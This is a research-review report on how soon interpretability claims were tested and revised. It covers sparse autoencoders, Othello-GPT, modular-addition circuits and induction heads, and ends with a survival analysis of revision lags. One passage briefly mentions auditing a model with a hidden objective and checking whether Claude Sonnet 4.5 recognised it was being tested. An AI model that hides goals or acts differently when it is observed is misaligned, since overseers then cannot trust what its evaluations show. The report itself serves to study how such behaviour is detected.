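### Different seeds, different latents

If a model computes in a fixed set of units, two autoencoders trained on it should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (January 2025). They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initialization. An algorithm then paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize overall similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction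 and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

In a small model, Pythia 160M, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, they shared 30%. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. Many of these were easy to describe. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another dictionary was unrelated. A researcher who trains one autoencoder will therefore miss concepts that another run would have found.

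How much sparse autoencoders disagree depends on their design. Earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement for GPT-2, using smaller dictionaries and the older sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this penalty gives more stable latents than the newer method of keeping only the k largest activations. They also found less agreement in larger dictionaries, and the laboratories had been making their dictionaries larger.

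Dictionaries can have different latents yet contain the same information. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), later work by Gerasimov and others found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and fall into small groups of directions that recur between runs. The dictionaries may represent the same plane with different axes. The disagreement between latents is therefore less alarming for anyone who needs only the information, but it is still evidence against the idea that individual latents are the model's units.

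Ghosh and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens came close to one trained on 500 million in reconstruction and in how well single latents detected concepts. But only 2% of its latents matched the larger run's, compared with 29% for an autoencoder trained on 50 million tokens. Standard scores can therefore approach their final values long before the latents stabilize. They also proved that two runs will converge on the same latents as data increase if certain assumptions hold, one of which is that the training objective has only one best dictionary. The experiments with different seeds cast doubt on that assumption.

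### Latents that split and combine

The claim about units also requires the units to be complete and indivisible. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested both properties in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Their co-author Lee Sharkey had also co-written the first of the founding papers in 2023.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a dictionary is complete by inserting latents from a larger dictionary into it, one at a time. Reconstruction improves if a latent adds information the smaller dictionary was missing. It gets worse if the latent only repeats what is already there, because the same information is then counted twice. Many latents improved reconstruction between successive dictionaries for GPT-2 small, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

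To test whether latents could be divided further, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for Einstein into parts that include "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The sparsity penalty helps explain why such combinations arise. For example, if shapes come in three colours and three forms, six latents can describe them all, one for each colour and each form, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary has room for nine latents, one for each combination, and needs only one active at a time, so it scores better on sparsity although it contains no new information.

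The second autoencoder has its own size and sparsity penalty, so the parts it finds may not be the true units either. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether such units exist. They recommended trying autoencoders of several sizes and using whichever suits the task, which keeps the method in use without claiming that it finds the true units.

### Dictionaries with random parts

A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They began with artificial activations built from 3,200 known feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real text. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all common ones, and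 the fourth recovered 43%.

The tests on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B used autoencoders with some parameters frozen or restricted during training. One version kept the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another kept the encoder at its random starting values. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move only as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.

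| Measure | Best-known random baseline result | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The soft-frozen baselines are only partly random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. That leaves a lot of room to learn in a space of thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The close results for reconstruction and editing come from this soft-frozen version. With a fully frozen decoder or encoder, explained variance fell to about 0.6, as did editing scores for one design. But with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will fit a given concept by chance, and even a fully frozen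 decoder matched the trained autoencoder at detecting concepts in one comparison, with a score of 0.70.

The experiment therefore undermines the evidence for all three claims more than the claims themselves. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their paper a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### How reliable the benchmarks are

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin scored the same autoencoder repeatedly with different random seeds, tracked scores during training, and used artificial data to see whether better dictionaries score higher.

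Two measures, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed. For spurious correlation removal, researchers train a biased classifier, for example on data where all the doctors are men, and check how much of the bias disappears when they switch off the latents for gender. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on this measure than 11 of 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off the latents for one category damages only the classifier for that category. When researchers switched off many latents at once, scores on both measures fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

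The most reliable measure was based on the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled for their negative result, but even it separated variants of the same design poorly. When Chanin compared four similar autoencoders, each trained from three random seeds, a different autoencoder scored highest for each seed on several measures.

In the audit, Chanin estimates that single-run scores must differ by about 0.035 to be meaningful when one latent has to detect a concept, and by about 0.016 for automatic descriptions. If these thresholds also apply to the random baselines, the 0.03 gap in concept detection may be noise, but the 0.03 gap in descriptions is probably a small but real advantage of training.

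Reported improvements can also be hard to judge. Matryoshka autoencoders, introduced in 2025, nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct the activations by itself. This is meant to reduce absorption, in which specific latents take over parts of a general one. Smith and colleagues thought the design had made substantial progress against absorption. But on the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, it was one of three designs that recovered less than a tenth of the features. Both findings can be right, because reducing absorption does not guarantee that a dictionary finds rare features.

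### Latents that vanish in a paraphrase

A latent that is easy to describe can still be unreliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied autoencoders that keep only the k highest-scoring latents, and checked whether latents stay active when somebody rewords a text without changing its meaning.

A TopK sparse autoencoder keeps only the k highest-scoring latents active, so a small change in one latent's score can turn off another. With k = 2 and scores of 5.00, 1.02 and 1.01, the first two latents are active. If rewording the input raises the last score to 1.03, the latent at 1.02 turns off even though its own score hasn't changed. Such near-ties are more common when k is large. In GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 128 cut the chance that a rare latent stayed active after a paraphrase from 64.5% to 49.7%, while common latents were much more stable. Reconstruction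 improved at the same time, so the reconstruction score alone would not have revealed this loss of stability.

Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps active latents ranked above their closest competitors in the paraphrase, which raised the survival rate of rare latents by 8.83 percentage points. Some rare latents may respond to particular wording and should drop out when that wording changes. But rare concepts are the main reason for building large dictionaries, and a safety monitor could hardly rely on a latent that stops activating when someone rephrases the request.

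### Finding concepts that nobody specified

In June 2025, Peng, Movva and colleagues published the best general defence of sparse autoencoders, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They noticed that the negative results all came from tasks in which the researcher names the concept beforehand, such as detecting it, steering towards it or unlearning it. Labelled examples or a prompt usually work better for these tasks, and prompts have the further advantage that developers train models to follow instructions. But neither helps a researcher who doesn't know which concept to look for, whereas an autoencoder supplies a long list of candidates.

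The successes cited are both cases where the researchers didn't have to guess the answer first. One study trained autoencoders on news headlines and speeches in the US Congress to find concepts that predict how many readers click on a headline or which party a speaker belongs to. The other, by Anthropic, used a method closely related to the sparse autoencoder to study what Claude represents when it adds numbers or plans a line of verse.

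Peng and colleagues' distinction fits the evidence well, though they drew it after most of the evidence was in. The search for faulty datasets fits less well. It is a discovery task, but Kantamneni and colleagues eventually matched the latents with ordinary probes, though this took more effort. The latents' remaining advantage may be convenience, which matters when a researcher has limited time. Latents also don't have to be the model's true units to be useful for discovery. A list of latents that differs between seeds can still contain a good idea, as long as somebody tests the idea separately.

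Auditing a model is also exploratory, because the auditor does not know what is wrong with it. Smith and colleagues were most hopeful about such uses, and pointed to a study in which Marks and others audited a model with a hidden objective. Anthropic has also used latents to assess its own models, for instance to study whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. These uses support a narrower claim about usefulness, that researchers can use latents to decide where to look and then confirm what is there with another method.

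### From the first dictionaries to the tests

The time it took to revise or qualify these findings can be counted from September 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues published their paper, or from May 2024, when the Golden Gate Bridge latent made sparse autoencoders widely known.

| Event | Date | Claim it bears on | Months after September 2023 | Months after May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning test, by Farrell and others | October 2024 | Useful | 13 | 5 |
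| AxBench, by Wu and colleagues | January 2025 | Useful; describable | 16 | 8 |
| Random networks, by Heap and colleagues | January 2025 | Evidence for the model's own units | 16 | 8 |
| Different seeds, by Paulo and Belrose | January 2025 | The model's own units | 16 | 8 |
| Completeness and indivisibility, by Leask and colleagues | February 2025 | The model's own units | 17 | 9 |
| Hard classification tasks, by Kantamneni and colleagues | February 2025 | Useful | 17 | 9 |
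| Harmful requests and change of priorities, by Smith and colleagues | March 2025 | Useful | 18 | 10 |
| Random dictionaries, by Korznikov and colleagues | February 2026 | Evidence for all three | 29 | 21 |
| Benchmark audit, by Chanin | May 2026 | Evidence for all three | 32 | 24 |

The date given for Leask and colleagues is slightly late, since Paulo and Belrose cite an anonymous version that was already under review in 2024. For the claim about usefulness, the change in practice is unusually easy to date because a leading team publicly announced its decision. The announcement came five months after the unlearning test and two months after AxBench, and the test with random dictionaries followed almost a year later.

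## Claims revised within months, and claims that held

Four claims from 2022 and 2023, less famous than the five discussed above, were each revised within ten months of first being stated. Another claim from 2022, about attention heads that continue repeated patterns, has survived several tests but had to be narrowed substantially once.

### The Othello board

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, October 2022) tested whether a network that only learns to continue sequences also represents the situation behind them. The network, Othello-GPT, was a small transformer trained on 20 million random games of Othello, a board game in which each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. It received lists of moves and never a board, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation could not explain this, because a version trained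 without the quarter of all possible games that open on square C5 still had an error rate of 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, not much better than the 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. To find out whether the network used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed one changed disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the adjustment. They concluded that the network represents the board, and that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

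The second conclusion lasted five months, until Neel Nanda's post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* in March 2023. The post described a neuron that responded to white on D1 and black on E2 at odd moves, and to the opposite colours at even moves. The network plays both sides, so it records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Nanda found that linear probes could read this information almost perfectly.

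Algebra shows why the original linear probes had to fail. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A linear probe for "black" computes a score am + bt + c, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones.

| Disc | Player to move | m | t | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
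| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | a + b + c |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | −a − b + c |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 | −a + b + c |
| White | White | 1 | −1 | a − b + c |

The two scores for black discs add up to 2c, as do the two for white discs, so no choice of a, b and c can make the first sum positive and the second negative. A probe with a hidden layer can combine m and t, and Nanda guessed that the original probes had learned to do that.

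The main results took Nanda about 20 hours, and he thanks Kenneth Li in the post for releasing the model, data and code. He calls the interventions the post's weakest part because they were only case studies. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) went beyond case studies in September. Adding a single direction to each layer's activations changed a disc's colour with 0.10 errors per position. The paper's linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the linear probe for colours and 98.7% for the nonlinear one.

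Martin Wattenberg had also co-written the original paper. According to Nanda, he had expected a truly nonlinear code, while Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted a linear one. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg write that their results do not contradict the first paper. The results strengthened its main claim, but its claim about nonlinearity did not hold. They also found that from about the middle of a game the network often settles on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, so it must have a way of finding them that doesn't rely on the full board.

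Researchers adopted the revision quickly. In October 2023, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reported 99.5% accuracy with similar probes, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) treats the linear board representation as established. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) reproduced the edits but found that changing the disc on A1 could also change the one on B2, because the directions for the two squares overlap.

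Researchers are still testing the larger claim that such networks acquire a model of the game. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) supports it with results from seven larger language models. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) limits it by showing that models that made legal moves nearly 100% of the time did not rely on the board when fine-tuned on new tasks.

### Addition on a circle

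Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, which is why three hours after ten on a clock is one. In August 2022, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) first described how a small transformer does this. The full paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), followed in January. Its transformer had one layer and was trained on 30% of all pairs of numbers modulo 113.

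The method is easier to see modulo 8. Place the numbers 0 to 7 around a circle at steps of 45°. To add 1 and 2, the network starts with the sines and cosines of 45° and 90° and combines them:

cos(45° + 90°) = cos 45° cos 90° − sin 45° sin 90° = −0.71
sin(45° + 90°) = sin 45° cos 90° + cos 45° sin 90° = 0.71

These are the coordinates of 135°, the angle for 3. The network then gives every possible answer c the score cos(135° − 45°c), which is 1 for 3, 0.71 for its neighbours 2 and 4, and −1 for 7. The real network used five circles with different step sizes and added the scores. The right answer scores highest on every circle, while a wrong answer that scores well on one circle tends to score badly on another.

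The evidence was unusually good. Removing the five frequencies that define these circles reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variance in the outputs.

In June 2023 Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that closely related networks do something else. They named the known method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A network that uses the Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 1 and 2, this lies at 67.5°, half the angle of the right answer. All pairs with the same modular sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so finding the line gives the answer. With w for the step size, the scores are

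Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it makes the two methods easy to tell apart.

| Sum modulo 8 | Right answer | Clock's score for it | Pizza's score for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0 + 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 0 + 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row the numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 6, whose sum is 0, is also the centre, so the Pizza cannot distinguish the two cases on this circle and needs other circles.

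Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer to add numbers modulo 59, with its attention fixed at a constant. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle left in place and 91.4% with three. On each of the three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who tested only the Clock formula would therefore have found a fairly good fit, even though the network does not use it.

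This narrowed the January claim without overturning it, since Zhong and colleagues also found the Clock in a standard transformer like the earlier one. Reducing the strength of attention, which the Clock uses for its multiplications, switched networks from the Clock to the other method. Many networks used neither method. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had arranged their numbers in circles. That fits poorly with *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), which calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

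McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, later argued that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one strategy. Each neuron responds to a group of answers that are close together on its own circle, and only the right answer belongs to all the active groups. Similarly, 14 is the only positive whole number below 15 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5. They predicted that the number of circles need only grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and their counts fitted this prediction well. Their account is compatible with both earlier ones because it describes the strategy without specifying the arithmetic used to carry it out.

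### Combining permutations

In February 2023, *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the circle idea to groups, which are sets of operations where combining any two gives an operation in the set. The 120 ways to reorder five objects are an example. The paper proposed that a network turns each operation into a matrix, multiplies the matrices and reads the answer from the product. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the Clock would be a special case of this method.

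In December 2023, Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the same set-up for reorderings of five and six objects and reported a different mechanism in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. Their networks sort reorderings into classes, called cosets, and work out the answer from class membership.

The simplest classes are even and odd reorderings, which take an even or odd number of swaps. Write s = 1 for even and s = −1 for odd. One kind of neuron computes max(0, s₁ − s₂), which is 2 if the first reordering is even and the second odd, and 0 otherwise. When it is active, the combined reordering must be odd. When it outputs 0, three combinations remain, and two of them give an even result. A second neuron, which computes max(0, s₂ − s₁), is active only for the third, so the result is even when both neurons output 0. Other neurons rule out particular objects in particular positions. There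 are 25 pairings of object and position, and together they are enough to identify any reordering of five objects.

McCracken and colleagues count this as a refutation of the claim that one matrix method covers all groups. Stander and colleagues needed "extensive effort" to understand why two teams had interpreted the same kind of network so differently, and concluded that confidence is very hard to reach even in such a simple setting. In October 2024, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues described a further circuit in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* and used formal proofs to check their explanation.

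### Neurons described by GPT-4

In May 2023 Bills and others used GPT-4 to describe individual neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations, as Cunningham and colleagues later did for latents. According to *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), more than 1,000 neurons got high-scoring descriptions. GPT-2 XL has about 307,000 neurons, so these were a small minority.

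Four months later, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied two harder tests to the descriptions. If a description reads "years", the first test requires the neuron to be active on all texts that mention years and on no others. A neuron that doesn't respond to "1066", or that responds to page numbers, counts against the description. The second test requires the neuron to causally affect how the model handles years. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect.

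The first result is more damaging. "All and only" is a strict standard, but most people would understand a one-word label that way. The second result doesn't settle whether a neuron responds to years, because the model could spread that information over so many neurons that removing one would have little effect. The scoring method remained in use after the criticism, and Heap and colleagues did not test it on random networks until January 2025.

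### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned Ottoline Bragg once and then reaches "Ottoline" again, the head makes "Bragg" more likely to come next, even if the name never appeared in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that such heads account for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to use what is already in its prompt.

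Olsson and colleagues rated the strength of their evidence separately for different types of model. In small models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning, and they called the heads its primary mechanism in those models. They called the same kind of evidence "only suggestive" for small models that also have MLPs, and they had not run the experiment on their full-scale models.

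Other researchers have since repeated the experiment of switching off induction heads on larger models, with a control that switches off equally many random heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) removed the 1% and 3% of heads with the strongest induction pattern from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and concluded that models need them to match patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all induction heads from three models. On artificial sequences, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing random heads made little difference. These sequences test exactly what induction heads do, so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary prompts.

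The claim about induction heads was narrowed mainly in 2025, when Yin and Steinhardt separated two abilities that are both called in-context learning. One is predicting words late in a text better than early ones, and the other is few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a handful of examples. Induction heads mattered more for the first, while function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate, mattered more for few-shot learning.

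In October 2026, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* found the same division in three models. It also found that models that gain layers during training, or that run their layers repeatedly, rely more on induction heads than an ordinary model does.

The 2022 paper had measured the first kind of learning and qualified its conclusion with the words "at least as we've chosen to evaluate it". Its specific claims have therefore held for four years, but the broader reading of its title, that induction heads explain how large models learn from examples, has not held.

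### What the quick revisions had in common

| Claim | First statement | First revision | Months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's board code is nonlinear | October 2022 | March 2023 | 5 | Refuted, while the main claim gained support |
| Transformers add with the Clock | January 2023 | June 2023 | 5 | Narrowed to some networks |
| Networks combine permutations by multiplying matrices | February 2023 | December 2023 | 10 | Refuted as a general account |
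| GPT-4's descriptions fit GPT-2 XL's neurons | May 2023 | September 2023 | 4 | Narrowed |

Counting from the post of August 2022 would double the second lag to ten months.

The first three claims concerned networks that an outsider could obtain easily or retrain with little compute, on tasks where a short program gives the right answer for every input. Released code also helped others check the Othello claim. The claims were precise enough to be shown wrong. For example, the Clock formula implies that the score for the right answer does not depend on a − b, which can be checked with a plot. There was also overlap between the people who made claims and those who revised them. Nanda co-wrote two of the claims in the table and revised a third.

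The descriptions of neurons don't fit this pattern, although they were tested soonest. GPT-2 XL is far larger than the other networks, and nobody has a list of what its neurons mean. But researchers could test each description because it was short and public and implied something about new texts.

A misreading of how networks do modular multiplication lasted about two years, even though the networks are just as small and the right answers just as certain. Work from 2024 suggested that networks need all frequencies at once to multiply, which would make their method much harder to interpret than the one they use for addition. In June 2026, *The Discrete-Log Clock* traced this impression to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition rather than multiplication.

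The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are successive powers of 2 modulo 5, with exponents 0, 1, 2 and 3. We can multiply 4 by 3 by adding their exponents, 2 + 3 = 5. The powers repeat every four steps, so an exponent of 5 is equivalent to 1, and the answer is 2. When the researchers put the numbers in this order, a few frequencies were enough to describe the network's computation, which was again addition on a circle.

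The mistake resembles the one about Othello, where researchers first probed for black and white pieces, but the network had recorded whether each piece was "mine" or "theirs". In both cases, researchers knew every correct output but could not tell from that which coordinates the network used.

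## The delays compared, with each other and with other machine learning claims

Ten of the claims described so far have dates precise enough to compare. The table lists them from oldest to newest. The main critical test is the one that most changed how researchers understood the claim. Choosing that test takes judgement. For four of the ten claims, it came later than the first test with data.

| Claim | First statement | First doubt | First test with data | Main critical test | First reply | Months to first test | Months to main test |
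|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps show what a classifier used | Dec 2013 | Oct 2016 | Oct 2016 | Oct 2018 | Jun 2018 | 34 | 58 |
| Attention weights explain outputs | Sep 2014 | Aug 2016 | Feb 2019 | Feb 2019 | Aug 2019 | 53 | 53 |
| Knowledge neurons hold facts | Apr 2021 | Feb 2022 | Feb 2022 | May 2024 | – | 10 | 37 |
| Causal tracing shows where to edit | Feb 2022 | Jan 2023 | Jan 2023 | Jan 2023 | – | 11 | 11 |
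| Othello-GPT's board code is nonlinear | Oct 2022 | Mar 2023 | Mar 2023 | Mar 2023 | Sep 2023 | 5 | 5 |
| Contrast-consistent search finds knowledge | Dec 2022 | Dec 2022 | Mar 2023 | Dec 2023 | Mar 2023 | 3 | 12 |
| Transformers add with the Clock | Jan 2023 | Jun 2023 | Jun 2023 | Jun 2023 | – | 5 | 5 |
| Networks multiply matrices to combine permutations | Feb 2023 | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | – | 10 | 10 |
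| GPT-4's descriptions fit neurons | May 2023 | Sep 2023 | Sep 2023 | Sep 2023 | – | 4 | 4 |
| Sparse autoencoders recover a model's features | Sep 2023 | Sep 2024 | Sep 2024 | Jan 2025 | May 2025 | 12 | 16 |

A dash means there is no clearly dated reply. The first reply about saliency maps predates the main test because it answered the workshop version of that test. For causal tracing, the first doubt and the first test appeared in the same paper, by Hase and colleagues, who knew of no earlier work that mainly examined how locating a fact relates to editing it.

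The wait for a test was usually much longer than the wait for a reply to it. The first broad test of attention came 53 months after the claim, and Wiegreffe and Pinter answered it with new experiments six months later. Burns answered the first test of contrast-consistent search in the first comment under it. The full saliency tests are an exception, since Yona and Greenfeld published their modified version three years after them.

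The lags also depend on which starting date is used. Other reasonable choices would shorten the attention lag to 26 months and the saliency lag to 46 months, and would lengthen the Clock lag from 5 months to 10.

### Whether the delays have shortened

The last column suggests that the delays have become shorter. The main tests of the three oldest claims came after 58, 53 and 37 months, while those of the seven later claims all came within 16 months. If we shuffled the ten lags at random, the chance that the three oldest claims would get the three longest lags would be 1 in 120.

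But the table could hardly have come out any other way, because a claim enters it only once somebody has revised it, so recent claims can only contribute short lags. This is called right truncation. The claim about GPT-4's descriptions dates from May 2023, so it was 43 months old in December 2026. If nobody had tested it until 2028, its lag would be at least 56 months, and it would be missing from a table compiled now. Of the seven later claims, only causal tracing is old enough to have shown a lag of 53 months.

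The same problem may affect a finding about retractions. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* found that the median delay between publication and retraction was two years and that the delay had greatly shortened in recent years. It concluded that scientists were responding faster than ever. If the paper grouped the delays by year of publication, some shortening was guaranteed, because an article published a year before data collection can't have a delay of two years.

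One remedy is to compare the claims over the same length of time. All ten are at least 39 months old, so we can check which ones researchers tested within 36 months.

| Tested within 36 months | Claims from 2013 to 2021 | Claims from 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| By the main critical test | 0 of 3 | 7 of 7 |
| By any test with data | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 |

The contrast is large for the main test but nearly disappears for the first test. Even with the equal window, the table still misses slow revisions of recent claims. An old claim could enter the table if somebody revised it at any time in about twelve years, but a claim from 2023 had to be revised within about three.

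Two cases outside the table also don't fit a steady decline in delays. Integrated gradients, a saliency method from March 2017, drew its first serious criticism after about 15 months, roughly as quickly as sparse autoencoders did. The misreading of how networks do modular multiplication dates from 2024 and lasted about two years. The dates show at most that prominent claims from 2022 and 2023 got a serious test sooner than the two prominent claims from 2013 and 2014. How much sooner is unclear, because each of the two older delays is much shorter when measured from another reasonable starting date.

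### Adding the claims that held

All ten claims are in the table because somebody revised them. This kind of selection on the outcome is common in writing about interpretability. Chaszczewicz's histories of explainers for images, text and graphs, for example, are illustrative case studies, not a sample. We can use an average over revised claims to describe how long revision took when it happened, but not to estimate how long a new claim is likely to last.

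The Kaplan–Meier estimate is the standard way to include unfinished cases without assuming how they end. *Quantifying Attrition in Science* (2024) uses it to study how long scientists keep publishing. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) applies it to a question closer to this report's, how long Wikipedia articles cite a retracted paper without correction. When the data were collected, 32.9% of the problematic citations were still uncorrected. Leaving them out would have made Wikipedia's editors look faster than they were.

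The estimated share of claims that remain unrevised after t months is

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), taken over all revision times tᵢ up to t

where dᵢ is the number of claims revised at time tᵢ and nᵢ is the number still under observation and unrevised just before it. An unrevised claim counts in n for as long as it has been observed, then drops out without counting as a revision. Statisticians call such a claim right-censored, because observation ended before any revision happened. The median is the time at which S first falls to 0.5 or below.

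The five main cases have lags of 11, 12, 16, 53 and 58 months. If the sample includes only these cases, the median lag is 16 months, when the share not yet revised (S) falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

Now add four claims that have held so far:

- Sparse autoencoders are useful for finding concepts that nobody specified (June 2025, observed for 18 months).
- Othello-GPT has a linear code for "mine" and "yours" (March 2023, 45 months).
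- Induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning in small attention-only models (2022, at least 48 months).
- Othello-GPT represents the board (October 2022, 50 months).

| Months | Five revised claims: n | Five revised claims: S | With four unrevised claims: n | With four unrevised claims: S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.80 | 9 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.60 | 8 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.40 | 7 | 0.67 |
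| 53 | 2 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 58 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At 16 months, S is now (8/9) × (7/8) × (6/7) = 0.67. All four unrevised claims drop out before the next revision, so only the attention and saliency claims are still under observation at 53 months. The revision of the attention claim then halves S to 0.33, and the median rises from 16 months to 53.

That jump is not good evidence that interpretability claims typically last four and a half years. The new median depends on two claims from 2013 and 2014, and adding the other five revised claims from the first table, with lags of 4, 5, 5, 10 and 37 months, brings it back down. In the resulting sample of fourteen, S falls to exactly 0.5 at 16 months. The median depends heavily on which claims are included, and these were not drawn at random from a full list.

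"Unrevised" covers both claims that nobody has tested and claims that passed their tests, and Kaplan–Meier treats both as revisions that haven't happened yet. The claim that Othello-GPT represents the board counts above as 50 months without revision, but researchers tested it again after five months and found better evidence for it. If we want to measure how long claims go unchecked, that claim should count as an event at five months. A true claim may never be revised, so a long time without revision doesn't mean that researchers were slow to check it.

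### Whether other machine learning claims are tested sooner

Interpretability claims and other machine learning claims show about the same range of delays before being revised or qualified, so there is little evidence that interpretability claims survive unchecked for longer.

| Claim | First statement | Challenge | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condensing a dataset protects privacy | 2022 | 2022 | Under a year |
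| Large language models gain abilities abruptly | June 2022 | April 2023 | 10 months |
| New losses greatly improve deep metric learning | About 2016 onwards | March 2020 | Up to 4 years |
| A formula gives the exact effect of best-of-n sampling | 2020 | 2024 | About 4 years |
| New algorithms improve deep reinforcement learning | About 2015 onwards | 2021 | Up to 6 years |

The second row is the best-known case. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Ten months later, Schaeffer and others argued that all-or-nothing scoring created the appearance of many such jumps. Suppose an answer needs ten correct tokens in a row. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time produces the whole answer 11% of the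 time, while one that gets each token right 95% of the time produces it 60% of the time, so a modest gain per token looks like a large jump in ability. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that smoother measures remove some of the jumps but not all of them, so the criticism narrowed the original claim. The lag is close to those for causal tracing and contrast-consistent search.

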